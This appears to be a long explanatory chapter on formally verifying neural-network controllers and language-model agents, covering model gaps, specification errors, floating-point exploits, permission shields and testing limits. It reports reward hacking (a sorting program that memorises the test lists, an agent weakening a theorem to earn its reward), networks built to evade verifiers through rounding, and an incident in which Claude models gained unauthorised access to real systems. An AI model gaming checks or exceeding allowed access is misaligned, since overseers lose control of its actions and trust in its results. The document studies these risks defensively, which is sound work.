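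4. The deployed system is the one that the engineers verified.

Therefore the deployed system meets the requirement.

A verifier establishes only the first premise. The argument is valid, so its conclusion can be false only if some premise is false. If the engineers give each of the last three premises a 5% chance of being false, the probability that the requirement fails could be as high as 15%, the sum of the three, however rigorous the proof. A system can still work well when a premise is false, but the proof is then no longer a reason to expect it to.

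### A verified car in a real hallway

Most verification methods assume that the system's dynamics are known or accurately approximated, according to Marzari and colleagues. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tested how much depends on this assumption on a real one-tenth-scale racing car. The car drove through hallways with right-angled turns at up to about 2.4 m/s. Its only sensor was a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, and a neural network chose the steering angle.

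A full lidar scan has 1,081 rays, but the verifier could handle only about 40. The researchers therefore used 21 rays and trained 12 networks, six with DDPG and six with TD3, its more stable successor. Their model consisted of the car's equations of motion and the hallway's geometry. They tried to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm range would stay at least 30 cm from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to get through the first turn. The proof succeeded for seven of the 12 networks.

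They then drove each network ten times in a real hallway with the same dimensions. The main difference from the model was that the hallway had reflective surfaces. When a ray bounces off one, the car detects open space where there is a wall. The researchers covered most of these surfaces for one set of runs and left them uncovered for another:

| Networks | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, surfaces uncovered |
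|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| 6 trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| 6 trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

In the uncovered hallway, one verified network crashed in all ten runs and another in eight. The proofs may still be correct, because the model they were based on contained no reflections.

Ivanov and colleagues write that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the surfaces were covered. Their counts don't support this, because 91% of the verified networks' runs were safe, compared with 90% for the others. The counts do suggest that the model was fairly accurate without reflections. With reflections, the algorithm used to train a network was a much better predictor of crashes than whether the network had been verified.

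Verification did give some warning of the crashes. The verifier had to cut the starting range into 0.2 cm pieces for the two verified networks that crashed most, while 0.5 cm pieces were enough for the other five. Ivanov and colleagues interpret the need for smaller pieces as a sign that a network may be less robust to input changes.

### Making the model more realistic

The engineers could add reflections to the model, but the next crash may have a cause nobody thought of. No proof can show that a list of disturbances is complete. Several methods narrow the gap between the model and reality, but none eliminates it.

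One approach is to replace exact predictions with uncertainty sets. Anderson and colleagues do this in their worst-case models for REVEL, for example by enclosing curved functions between straight lines, but the guarantee holds only if the sets are large enough.

Engineers can also learn the errors from data, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did for a pendulum. Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) did this for the racing car's lidar in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*. They trained a network on 115 recorded runs to predict which rays would fail at each position of the car. A second network cleaned up faulty scans before they reached the controller. They then proved that the car would get safely through a turn despite the predicted faults. The proof required splitting the starting range into 8,236 pieces, each of which took about three hours on average.

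This is a clear improvement on a model without reflections, but the new proof depends on the learned model of the faults. For one controller that crashed in every real run, this model predicted that 29% of runs would be safe. The steering angles it led to were usually close to those from real scans but sometimes differed by the full 30 degrees, and the proof did not account for this error. Waite and colleagues verified a controller that had already driven safely in nine of ten real runs, and they did not test the improved system on the car.

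Cameras are even harder to model. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that the inputs a network will meet in operation usually have no precise mathematical definition. Specifications therefore tend to cover small regions around the training examples. For a simulated car that must climb a hill, Waite and colleagues avoided this problem by training a network to generate the camera image for each position. Two more networks added blur and changes in contrast. The researchers could then verify the whole loop, but only for images of 20 by 30 pixels and the kinds of noise they had included.

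Engineers can also check the model's assumptions while the system is running, but the check may come too late. Suppose the cart approaches the wall at 2 m/s and starts full braking 1 m away, which should be just enough to stop it. If the motor has only 80% of its rated strength, the cart hits the wall after 0.69 seconds, at 0.9 m/s. At that moment it is only 9.5 cm ahead of the model's prediction. If each position reading can be 5 cm off, the difference between two readings can be 10 cm off, so a check that never raises false alarms would not have detected the fault. The engineers should instead test the brakes on every trip while the cart is still far from the wall.

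### When the specification is wrong

A proof establishes only what the specification requires, even if the specification's author meant something else. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the engineers who designed the ACAS Xu software wrote the original properties for its networks. None of these properties requires the aircraft to stay apart over time, so checking them could not reveal the collisions that Bak and Tran found.

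Rewards can be wrong in the same way, which can lead to reward hacking. Suppose the cart's designers want it to reach the target, so they give it one point each time it enters the 10 cm band. A cart that drives to the target and stays there earns one point, while a cart that rocks 1 cm to either side of the band's edge enters the band every 0.4 seconds and earns 25 points in ten seconds.

Verification detects this problem only if the specification doesn't contain the same mistake. Compare

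$$\Diamond\Box\,(|p-2| \le 0.1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Box\Diamond\,(|p-2| \le 0.1)$$

The two formulas differ only in the order of two symbols. The left one requires the cart to stay in the band from some moment on, and the rocking cart violates it. The right one requires only that the cart keep returning to the band, so a verifier would correctly prove that the rocking cart satisfies it.

Designers of real controllers also have to correct rewards that work against the task. Ivanov and colleagues gave their car 10 points for each step without a crash and subtracted 0.05 times the square of the steering angle to encourage smooth driving. If the angle is in degrees, the penalty for steering at the full 15 degrees is 11.25 points, more than the reward for a safe step. They did not apply this penalty in turns, because training could otherwise have settled on a poor policy.

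Anderson and colleagues warn that correct safety specifications are hard to write, so "inexpert users may feel an unwarranted sense of security". They add that an inadequate model of the environment could also cause misplaced confidence.

### Can people check a specification?

Having people review the specification may not be a reliable safeguard. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, to judge whether sets of constraints in signal temporal logic would keep an agent out of harm and let it complete its task in a capture-the-flag game. They were right only 45% of the time on average. They also tended to approve the specifications, which made them less accurate on the invalid ones that a review most needs to catch.

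The experiment covered only one game and one notation, and the researchers suggest that better presentation and training might help. But misunderstandings are dangerous because a verifier can't detect them. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) points out that a tool applies the property the user wrote, whether or not the user understood it.

Low-level file formats make errors more likely. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the format used in the verification competition. The first version of VNN-LIB also had no well-defined syntax, so each tool read the files in a subtly different way. In 2026 the competition introduced a new version that has a formal grammar and allows a specification to refer to several networks.

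Engineers can also test a specification before using it by checking that it accepts recordings of good runs and rejects recordings of bad ones. They would catch the formula with the symbols in the wrong order by testing it on a recording of the rocking cart. They should also check that the input set isn't empty. If someone swaps the limits and asks about positions above 1.4 m and below 1 m, no such position exists, so every property is trivially true.

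These tests won't reveal a requirement that nobody thought of. To find more requirements, engineers use hazard analysis, which starts from possible harms and works back to their causes. The cart could hit the wall because it brakes late, because its sensor is wrong, because its motor is weak, or because someone switches it on while it is rolling. Each cause leads to a requirement, such as "the policy takes control only when the cart is at rest", or to an assumption that the engineers must justify. They can still overlook a cause, but they are less likely to than if they start from the policy's inputs and outputs.

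### Rounding errors and attacks that use them

Most proofs about neural networks treat weights and outputs as exact real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds the result of each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. The 64-bit format gives the correct answer, 1. The order of operations also matters, since subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1 in both formats.

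In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used floating-point rounding errors to attack image classifiers that a complete verifier had certified as robust. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just prove that small changes would not alter its class. They also used the verifier to help find a nearby image for which the correct class was barely ahead. They then made tiny random changes to this image, looking for one where rounding errors put another class ahead. The attack worked in 82 of 320 cases across five ways of computing the same network. The Winograd method, which is fast but less accurate, accounted for 32 of the 82.

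A network can also be designed to behave differently depending on where it runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built classifiers with a neuron that computes a sum like the one above, and used its output to switch the network to wrong answers. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another network's answers depended on the order of additions. On the same graphics processor and software, its accuracy was 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time. All eight verifiers they tested missed the network that depended on precision and the hardest of three that depended on order.

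None of these networks was a controller, and the attacks required either carefully chosen inputs or control over the weights. Ordinary rounding errors may be harmless in practice. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a formally verified program that certifies the robustness of image classifiers. For three ordinary networks, he found false certificates, but only for changes to the image of at most about two millionths, far too small to matter. He found no false certificates when he searched around ordinary test images for changes of the usual size.

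But the program could not distinguish these networks from dangerous ones. Murray added a million to every neuron in one network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but in floating-point arithmetic the rounding errors become about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of these certificates were false. For a network trained on harder images, 7.9% of the certificates were false. This matters to anyone who verifies a network that someone else has trained.

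A policy is safer from rounding errors if its proof has a margin. The two-neuron cart policy always outputs −0.2 between 1 and 1.4 m, so ordinary rounding errors, typically less than a millionth for such a small network, can't make its output positive. Engineers still have to calculate how large the errors can be. Jia and Rinard warn against allowing for them by verifying for a change of 0.1 and claiming robustness only to 0.09999, because a network can magnify errors by any amount.

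### A new rule for counterexamples

Rounding also causes problems for the verification competition, where one tool may report a proof of a property and another a counterexample to it. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that fell short of violating the property by no more than a small tolerance. For example, the cart policy always outputs −0.2, so the property that its output stays below −0.19995 is true. With a tolerance of 0.0001, however, −0.2 would count as a violation, so the organisers could judge both tools correct.

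In 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore changed the rule so that a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software. The counterexample can show that another tool's proof is wrong only if the resulting output also violates the property exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the tool that claimed the proof loses none. The organisers acknowledge that their own run also involves rounding, so a borderline counterexample might be valid on one computer and not on another.

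### Sound arithmetic and checkable proofs

Several methods extend a proof from real numbers to the rounded arithmetic that a deployed network uses. Murray's method calculates how far rounding can move the network's outputs and requires a correspondingly larger margin. The larger margin ruled out few certificates on most of his networks, and the check takes milliseconds per image. He proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a proof, but the certifier he ran is an unverified Python program.

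Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the order and precision of every operation in the deployed system, so that a verifier can follow the same computation. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate results to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the step sizes are large compared with the possible errors, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the errors.

A verifier may also contain ordinary bugs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes verifying a mature tool directly as close to infeasible, because the tool is a large and complex library. The tool can instead output a proof that a much simpler program checks. For example, exact search on the two-neuron policy ruled out one case because it required both $1 \le x$ and $x \le 0.8$. Adding these inequalities cancels $x$ and leaves $1 \le 0.8$, which is false. The checker only has to do this addition, however long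 the verifier took to find the contradiction.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a checker that does such sums in exact fractions, so the result doesn't depend on the solver's rounding. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the problem and of the numbers in it. *TorchLean* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to check outside results against the same definition of the network that the software runs.

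Checkable proofs are especially useful when a result about a network is one step in a larger proof about a whole system. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes a tool that can import such results into several proof assistants. In Imandra, one of these assistants, the imported results are currently axioms, so a bug in the verifier could invalidate the larger proof. Imandra already has a verified checker for network proofs, which could replace these axioms. Even a checked proof doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network if the proof is about real numbers.

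### Conversion, compression and retraining

Engineers usually convert a trained network to a standard format, ONNX, before they verify it, so the proof applies to the converted network. Cordeiro and colleagues note that ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. The documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence with no mathematical specification. The verifier and the deployed software may therefore compute slightly different functions from the same file.

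Quantisation deliberately changes the network, storing its numbers with fewer digits so that it runs faster on a small processor. Suppose the cart's computer rounds the gentle policy's acceleration to the nearest multiple of 0.25 m/s². For a cart at rest at 2.12 m, the original policy outputs −0.12 m/s², which rounds to zero. The cart stays there forever, outside the 10 cm band, although the original policy would have brought it to the target.

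Retraining can change every weight, so the old proof no longer applies, even if the new policy scores better in every test. Engineers can repeat the whole verification, but they may be able to reuse part of the old one. The gentle policy's proof allows for position errors of up to 5 cm, which change the requested acceleration by up to 0.05 m/s². With an accurate sensor, the same calculation covers any policy whose output stays within 0.05 m/s² of the gentle policy's. Rounding the gentle policy's output to multiples of 0.1 m/s² is therefore safe, but rounding to multiples of 0.25 m/s² can change it by 0.125 m/s², which the proof does not cover.

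To reuse the proof for a retrained network, the engineers only have to verify that the outputs of the old and new policies are close enough throughout the certified region. This check concerns single decisions, so they don't need to analyse the motion again. The first version of VNN-LIB could not express this check directly because a specification could refer to only one network, but the new version can.

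A shield makes updates even easier because its proof holds for any policy. Engineers need a new proof only if they change the shield itself, as REVEL does repeatedly. Anderson and colleagues suggest future research on incremental verification, which would reduce the effort of repeated proofs.

Changes to the hardware or surroundings can also invalidate a proof. If the engineers fit a heavier load or a different sensor, or move the cart to a slippery track, the model no longer describes the system, even if the policy is unchanged.

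## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Developers first train the model to predict existing text. They then reward it for useful answers, treating it as a policy that takes the text so far as its state and chooses the next token as its action.

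In an agent, some of the model's output is tool calls, which are instructions to other software, such as to search the web, run a program or send an email. The tool's result is added to the model's next input, so the agent works in a closed loop, as the cart does.

### Verifiable rewards

In the first widely used chatbots, the reward came from a second network, trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers have since added "verifiable rewards", which come from a program that checks each answer, for example by comparing the final result of a mathematics question with the known solution or by running tests on code.

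One common training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer with reward $r$ gets the score

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and the model answers a question eight times and is right twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answers a score of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers are right, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

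"Verifiable" here means that a program can check an answer during training, not that anyone has formally verified the policy. Passing a million of these checks does not prove that the model's next answer will be acceptable.

The check may also test less than the task requires. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts lists, and the checker tries the program on only three lists. A program that stores those three lists in sorted order and returns them gets the full reward, which is another case of reward hacking.

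Some developers use a proof checker such as Lean or Rocq to calculate the reward, so every accepted answer is a correct proof of the intended theorem. The policy that produced the answer remains unverified, however, and the same model may behave badly on other tasks, such as managing an email account.

### What blocks a proof about the model

Engineers might want to prove that no email in some set $X$ makes an agent call the tool that deletes files. Existing verifiers can't prove step-wise properties like this one for a modern language model.

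The most obvious obstacle to verifying these agents is their size. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion, over 7,000 times as many. The competition's benchmark closest to language was a sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters, which receives each sentence as 30 numbers.

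Architecture is a bigger problem than these figures suggest. Language models are transformers, and the competition's transformer benchmark contains two image classifiers with only 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. According to Ladner and colleagues, its designers kept the networks shallow and narrow, with two or three layers and three attention heads, because transformers are so hard to verify. Tools had to prove that an image keeps its classification when each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range, and the winning tool could prove only 123 of 200 such properties.

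The difficulty comes largely from attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens. For each token, the network gives every token it can draw on a score $s_i$, converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and takes a weighted average of the tokens' values $v_i$:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

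The weights always add up to 1, so if two tokens both have value 1, the true output is 1. But if each score can be anywhere between −1 and 1, each weight separately ranges from about 0.12 to 0.88. Interval arithmetic then puts the output between 0.24 and 1.76 because, as with the cart's two neurons, it allows combinations that can't occur.

Linear bounds can keep some of the relation between the weights, but in every layer they have to enclose an exponential, a division and several products of uncertain quantities. Marzari and colleagues list one formal method for transformers. It covers single decisions, and they classify it as not ready for reinforcement learning policies.

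A useful set of inputs is also hard to define. Verifiers of image classifiers let every pixel change slightly, but in text, deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a harmless rewording may change every token. Listing every input is impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ messages of just 20 tokens.

Verifying an agent is harder still because each token depends on the text before it, including the results of earlier tool calls. A verifier that joined one copy of the network per step, as CLIPPER does for small controllers, would need 10,000 copies of the model for an agent that writes 10,000 tokens.

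"The agent never deletes a file" is also usually false of the model alone for a simpler reason. Softmax also produces the probabilities of the next token, and it never outputs exactly zero. If the software picks tokens at random according to these probabilities, every possible tool call has some chance of occurring. If the chance of a harmful call is one in a billion and a million agents make a thousand calls each, their operators should expect about one harmful call. Engineers can prove an absolute rule only if something outside the model enforces it.

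To verify a whole run, engineers would also need a model of the environment. Two equations describe the cart's environment, but an agent's may include websites, other companies' software and people who reply to its emails. Even a restricted environment may differ from its description. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which the company's Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real systems. A safety proof that assumed no connection would not have applied to these runs.

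Finally, harm has no agreed specification comparable to the requirement that the cart stay above 0 m. A rule such as "never delete a file that the user wants to keep" depends on what the user wants, and the same medical advice can help one reader and injure another. Engineers can write exact rules about particular actions, but these cover only a small part of what people mean by a safe agent.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

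In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general approach that they called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a probability. For a policy $\pi$, a world model $M$ and a specification $\varphi$, the verifier then proves that

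$$P_M(\pi \text{ violates } \varphi) \le \varepsilon$$

For the shielded cart, $M$ is the equations of motion, $\varphi$ is the requirement to stay off the wall, and $\varepsilon$ is zero. The proposal extends this to powerful AI systems, whose world models might have to describe a hospital or a national power grid. The verifier could check each plan before the system carries it out, as a shield does, so the proposal doesn't necessarily require a proof about a trillion weights. ARIA, a British government research agency, began funding work on the approach in 2024 through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI.

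Andrew Dickson objected later that year that a proof gives strong guarantees only about a system of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology do not supply a complete set of symbolic rules for the physical world. Even if they did, he argued, engineers could rarely measure starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees about the real world. He added that engineers had understood such limits for decades, and he found it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification for AI safety had mostly dismissed them.

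*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, makes a similar objection to proposals that require a model of human biology. It points out that researchers don't know what much of human RNA does, and that the necessary calculations would involve quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art.

Steve Omohundro, who advocates provably safe AI, accepted most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He expected that within a decade adversaries would be much more powerful, making strong guarantees more valuable, and AI systems would be much better at mathematics, making proofs easier to find. If so, the slow adoption of formal methods in the past would be a poor guide to how widely they will be used.

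Omohundro was right that proofs would become easier to produce, as results from 2026 show. Easier proofs help with the first premise of the four-premise argument, that the policy meets the specification in the model. But they don't answer Dickson's main objection, which was to the second premise, that the model covers the real environment. A useful world model seems feasible for a power grid, whose physics engineers know well, but nobody has come close to building one for an agent that can write to anybody about anything.

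Some researchers try to replace the network with code they can verify. *Provably Safe AI*, another talk published by FAR.AI, describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the learned algorithm as Python code. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for verified programs, to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. The talk presents this as a toy example. The method requires a compact algorithm with an exact specification, which does not exist for a task like answering a customer's complaint.

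A less ambitious proposal is to use AI mainly to write verified software. *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports this, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because verified tools would not be competitive with generally capable AI, so people would build the general systems anyway. This seems right, but verified software can make those general systems safer to use.

### Permission rules on tool calls

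An agent affects the outside world through its tools, so engineers can put a small program between the agent and the tools to check every call. This program acts as a shield. Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop. The shop wants the total refunded on an order, $R$, never to exceed the price paid, $c$. The checker allows a refund of $r$ euros only if

$$r > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad R + r \le c$$

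and then adds $r$ to $R$. The total starts at zero, and an allowed refund can't take it above $c$, so it never exceeds $c$. On an order of €80, the checker allows a refund of €50, rejects a second refund of €50, and would still allow one of €30. Like the proof for the cart's shield, this one holds whatever the agent does.

A rule that checks each call separately can fail here, as it can for the cart. If the shop limits each refund to €50 but doesn't track the total refunded, an agent can pay out €5,000 on an €80 order by making 100 refunds.

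The proof also assumes that every payment goes through the checker, and that the check and the payment happen as a single step. If they were separate steps, two requests for €50 could arrive together, and the checker could compare both with a total of zero and let both be paid. The rule does not cover whether a customer deserves a refund, or whether the agent's message to the customer is true.

The refund checker has an easier job than the cart's shield in one respect, because refusing a payment leaves the total unchanged. The cart keeps moving, so its shield needs a fallback that will stop it in time. Refusal is riskier for an agent managing something that keeps changing on its own, such as a chemical process or an open financial position.

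Engineers can also verify the language they write the rules in. Amazon offers Cedar, a language for permission rules, for controlling agents' tool calls. Cedar's developers modeled the language in Lean and proved, for example, that a rule forbidding an action always overrides any rule that permits it. They compare the production software with this model on millions of random inputs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, recommend such comparisons as a low-effort way to catch errors, although these tests don't prove that the model and the software always agree.

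An agent can follow strict rules and still be useful. In 2025 researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich tested a design called CaMeL, in which one language model plans the tool calls from the user's request alone. A second model reads outside text, such as web pages and incoming emails, but cannot call tools. An interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from and checks each call against the rules before it runs. The protected agent completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected one. The protection depends on the interpreter being correct, but the interpreter is an ordinary program, which engineers can verify much more easily than a language model.

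### The software that an agent uses

Agents also rely on large amounts of ordinary software, which AI has made much easier to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a project with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests software with many automatically generated inputs. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. The researchers converted existing tests into specifications, so they didn't have to invent a requirement for each library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 of these programs exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash,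 a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, too many to test them all.

Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. Rocq checks every step, so nobody has to review the proofs by hand, which would be impossible at this length. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier tests had missed, and prepared fixes.

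For comparison, the proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, took 20 person-years. But the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires, whereas a decompression program that returns the wrong file without crashing would satisfy most of the new specifications. Claude did prove a stronger property in at least one case, that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard.

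The 239 proofs are about a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor, while most servers and laptops use other processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof for the x86 family, which is much more common and harder to model. The proof covers everything one compiled Linux program does from start to finish, and Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. Both projects verify compiled code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate their results.

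A partly verified library can still have bugs in its unverified parts. In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, an implementation of zlib. The blog kirancodes.me describes bugs later found in parts of lean-zip that the proofs did not cover.

Verified libraries make an agent's tools more reliable and harder to attack, but they don't restrict what the agent uses them for. For example, a verified email program will still send a message to the wrong person if the agent tells it to.

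### The code that an agent writes

Many agents write software, which people can verify without verifying the agent. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that people should have AI prove its code correct instead of reviewing the code themselves. It doesn't matter if a language model makes things up while searching for a proof, because the proof checker rejects invalid attempts and the model can try again. He predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks this happened within a year, pointing to a surge of new companies and interest from the developers of leading coding agents. But Keles warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

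The main risk is that the agent proves the wrong theorem. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a benchmark for programs that translate mathematics into Lean. The original statement, "if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$", was deliberately false, since the correct value is 45. One program made $x$ a natural number in its translation. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the condition is never met, and Lean will accept a proof of the false claim. This is the same mistake as writing a specification whose input set is empty.

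Language models often write formal statements that pass automated checks but don't match what they are meant to describe. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean, and 89.5% of its statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, language models wrote formal models of real distributed systems. The syntax was nearly perfect, but conformance to the systems' code was only about 46%. When researchers asked Claude to model one such system, it essentially reproduced the specification in the appendix of a well-known paper, which passed every check but had little to do with the system's code.

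An agent trained on verifiable rewards may make this worse. If it earns a reward whenever the checker accepts a proof, it can do so by weakening the theorem, which is often easier than fixing the program. Engineers can prevent this by writing the theorem themselves and not letting the agent change it. They can also generate the formal model with a fixed translation program, so that correcting an error in a translation rule fixes it everywhere the rule is used.

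Someone still has to check that the theorem expresses what the users want. The capture-the-flag experiment suggests that people do this badly. Language models are not yet a reliable substitute, since models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications in a study of programs in Verus, a verification tool for the language Rust.

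## Verification beside testing, monitoring and safety cases

Nobody can yet prove much about a language model, and a proof about a small controller still leaves open whether the model fits the real machine. Engineers therefore also test policies, watch them in operation and try to find out why they act as they do. Each kind of evidence supports a different conclusion:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it needs | What it misses |
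|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | a property holds in every case the model allows | a model, a specification and a policy that a verifier can handle | anything outside the model or the specification |
| Random testing | an upper limit on the failure rate, with a stated confidence | many independent runs under realistic conditions | very rare failures and untested conditions |
| Search for failures | that a failure exists, and how it happens | a simulator and some idea of where to look | failures where the search did not look |
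| Statistical certification | a decision to approve or reject, with a limited error rate | fixed test conditions and an acceptable failure rate | any change in conditions |
| Evaluation from past data | an estimate of a policy's average result before anyone runs it | records of similar decisions | actions that people rarely took in the past |
| Monitoring | that something unusual is happening now | a reliable signal and a safe response | failures that look normal or happen too fast |
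| Explanation | which inputs influenced a decision | a method that reflects what the policy really computes | how often the policy fails |

### How much a clean test record proves

If a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of runs, the chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after $n$ runs without a failure:

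$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand runs without a crash therefore show only that the cart crashes in at most about 0.3% of runs. The fast policy, which crashes once in a thousand runs, would pass such a test 37% of the time.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show that a system fails at most once in 10⁹ hours, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated the average wait for one failure in a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. The wait is about 1.1 million years when testing one copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies in parallel.

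Engineers could try to save time by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six fixes. If this trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes, and the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear. Extrapolation is even riskier for a policy that engineers retrain after each failure, because retraining can change every weight.

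Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But if their programmers tend to make the same mistakes, they might fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would think the system more than 300 times as reliable as it is. In the best-known experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Learned policies probably have the same weakness, since the ring attack on KataGo also beat other Go programs.

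Fast simulators can shorten the time that testing takes. Project Bluebird, a British research partnership developing AI agents for air traffic control, has a simulator that runs up to 200 times faster than real time (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026, *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*). Ten thousand copies running at that speed could simulate 3 billion hours in about two months. However, the failure rate measured in the simulator would apply to real traffic only if the simulator were accurate about events that happen once in a billion hours, and nobody has enough real data to check that.

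### Searching for rare failures

Engineers can find rare failures sooner by making them more common in simulation. Suppose the cart's brakes slip in one run in a thousand, its sensor independently glitches in one run in a thousand, and it crashes only if both happen. Ordinary simulation would produce about one crash per million runs. If the engineers raise both probabilities to one half, a quarter of the runs end in a crash. They then correct for the change by weighting each run:

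$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{crashes}} w, \qquad w = \frac{\text{probability of the run in reality}}{\text{probability of the run in the altered simulation}}$$

Each crash gets the weight $(0.001/0.5)^2 = 0.000004$. A thousand runs produce about 250 crashes, and averaging the weights over all the runs estimates the true crash probability, one in a million, typically to within about 5%. This method is called importance sampling.

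Importance sampling works only if the engineers make every important kind of failure more likely in the simulation. Suppose the cart also crashes whenever the floor is wet, which happens in one run in 100,000, and the engineers leave that probability unchanged. A thousand runs will almost certainly include no wet floor, so the estimate will stay near one in a million, although the true rate is 11 in a million. If one run does have a wet floor and no other fault, its weight will be about 4, and the estimate will jump to 0.4%, more than 300 times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to harmful outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can make the estimate collapse even when the altered simulation produces many failures.

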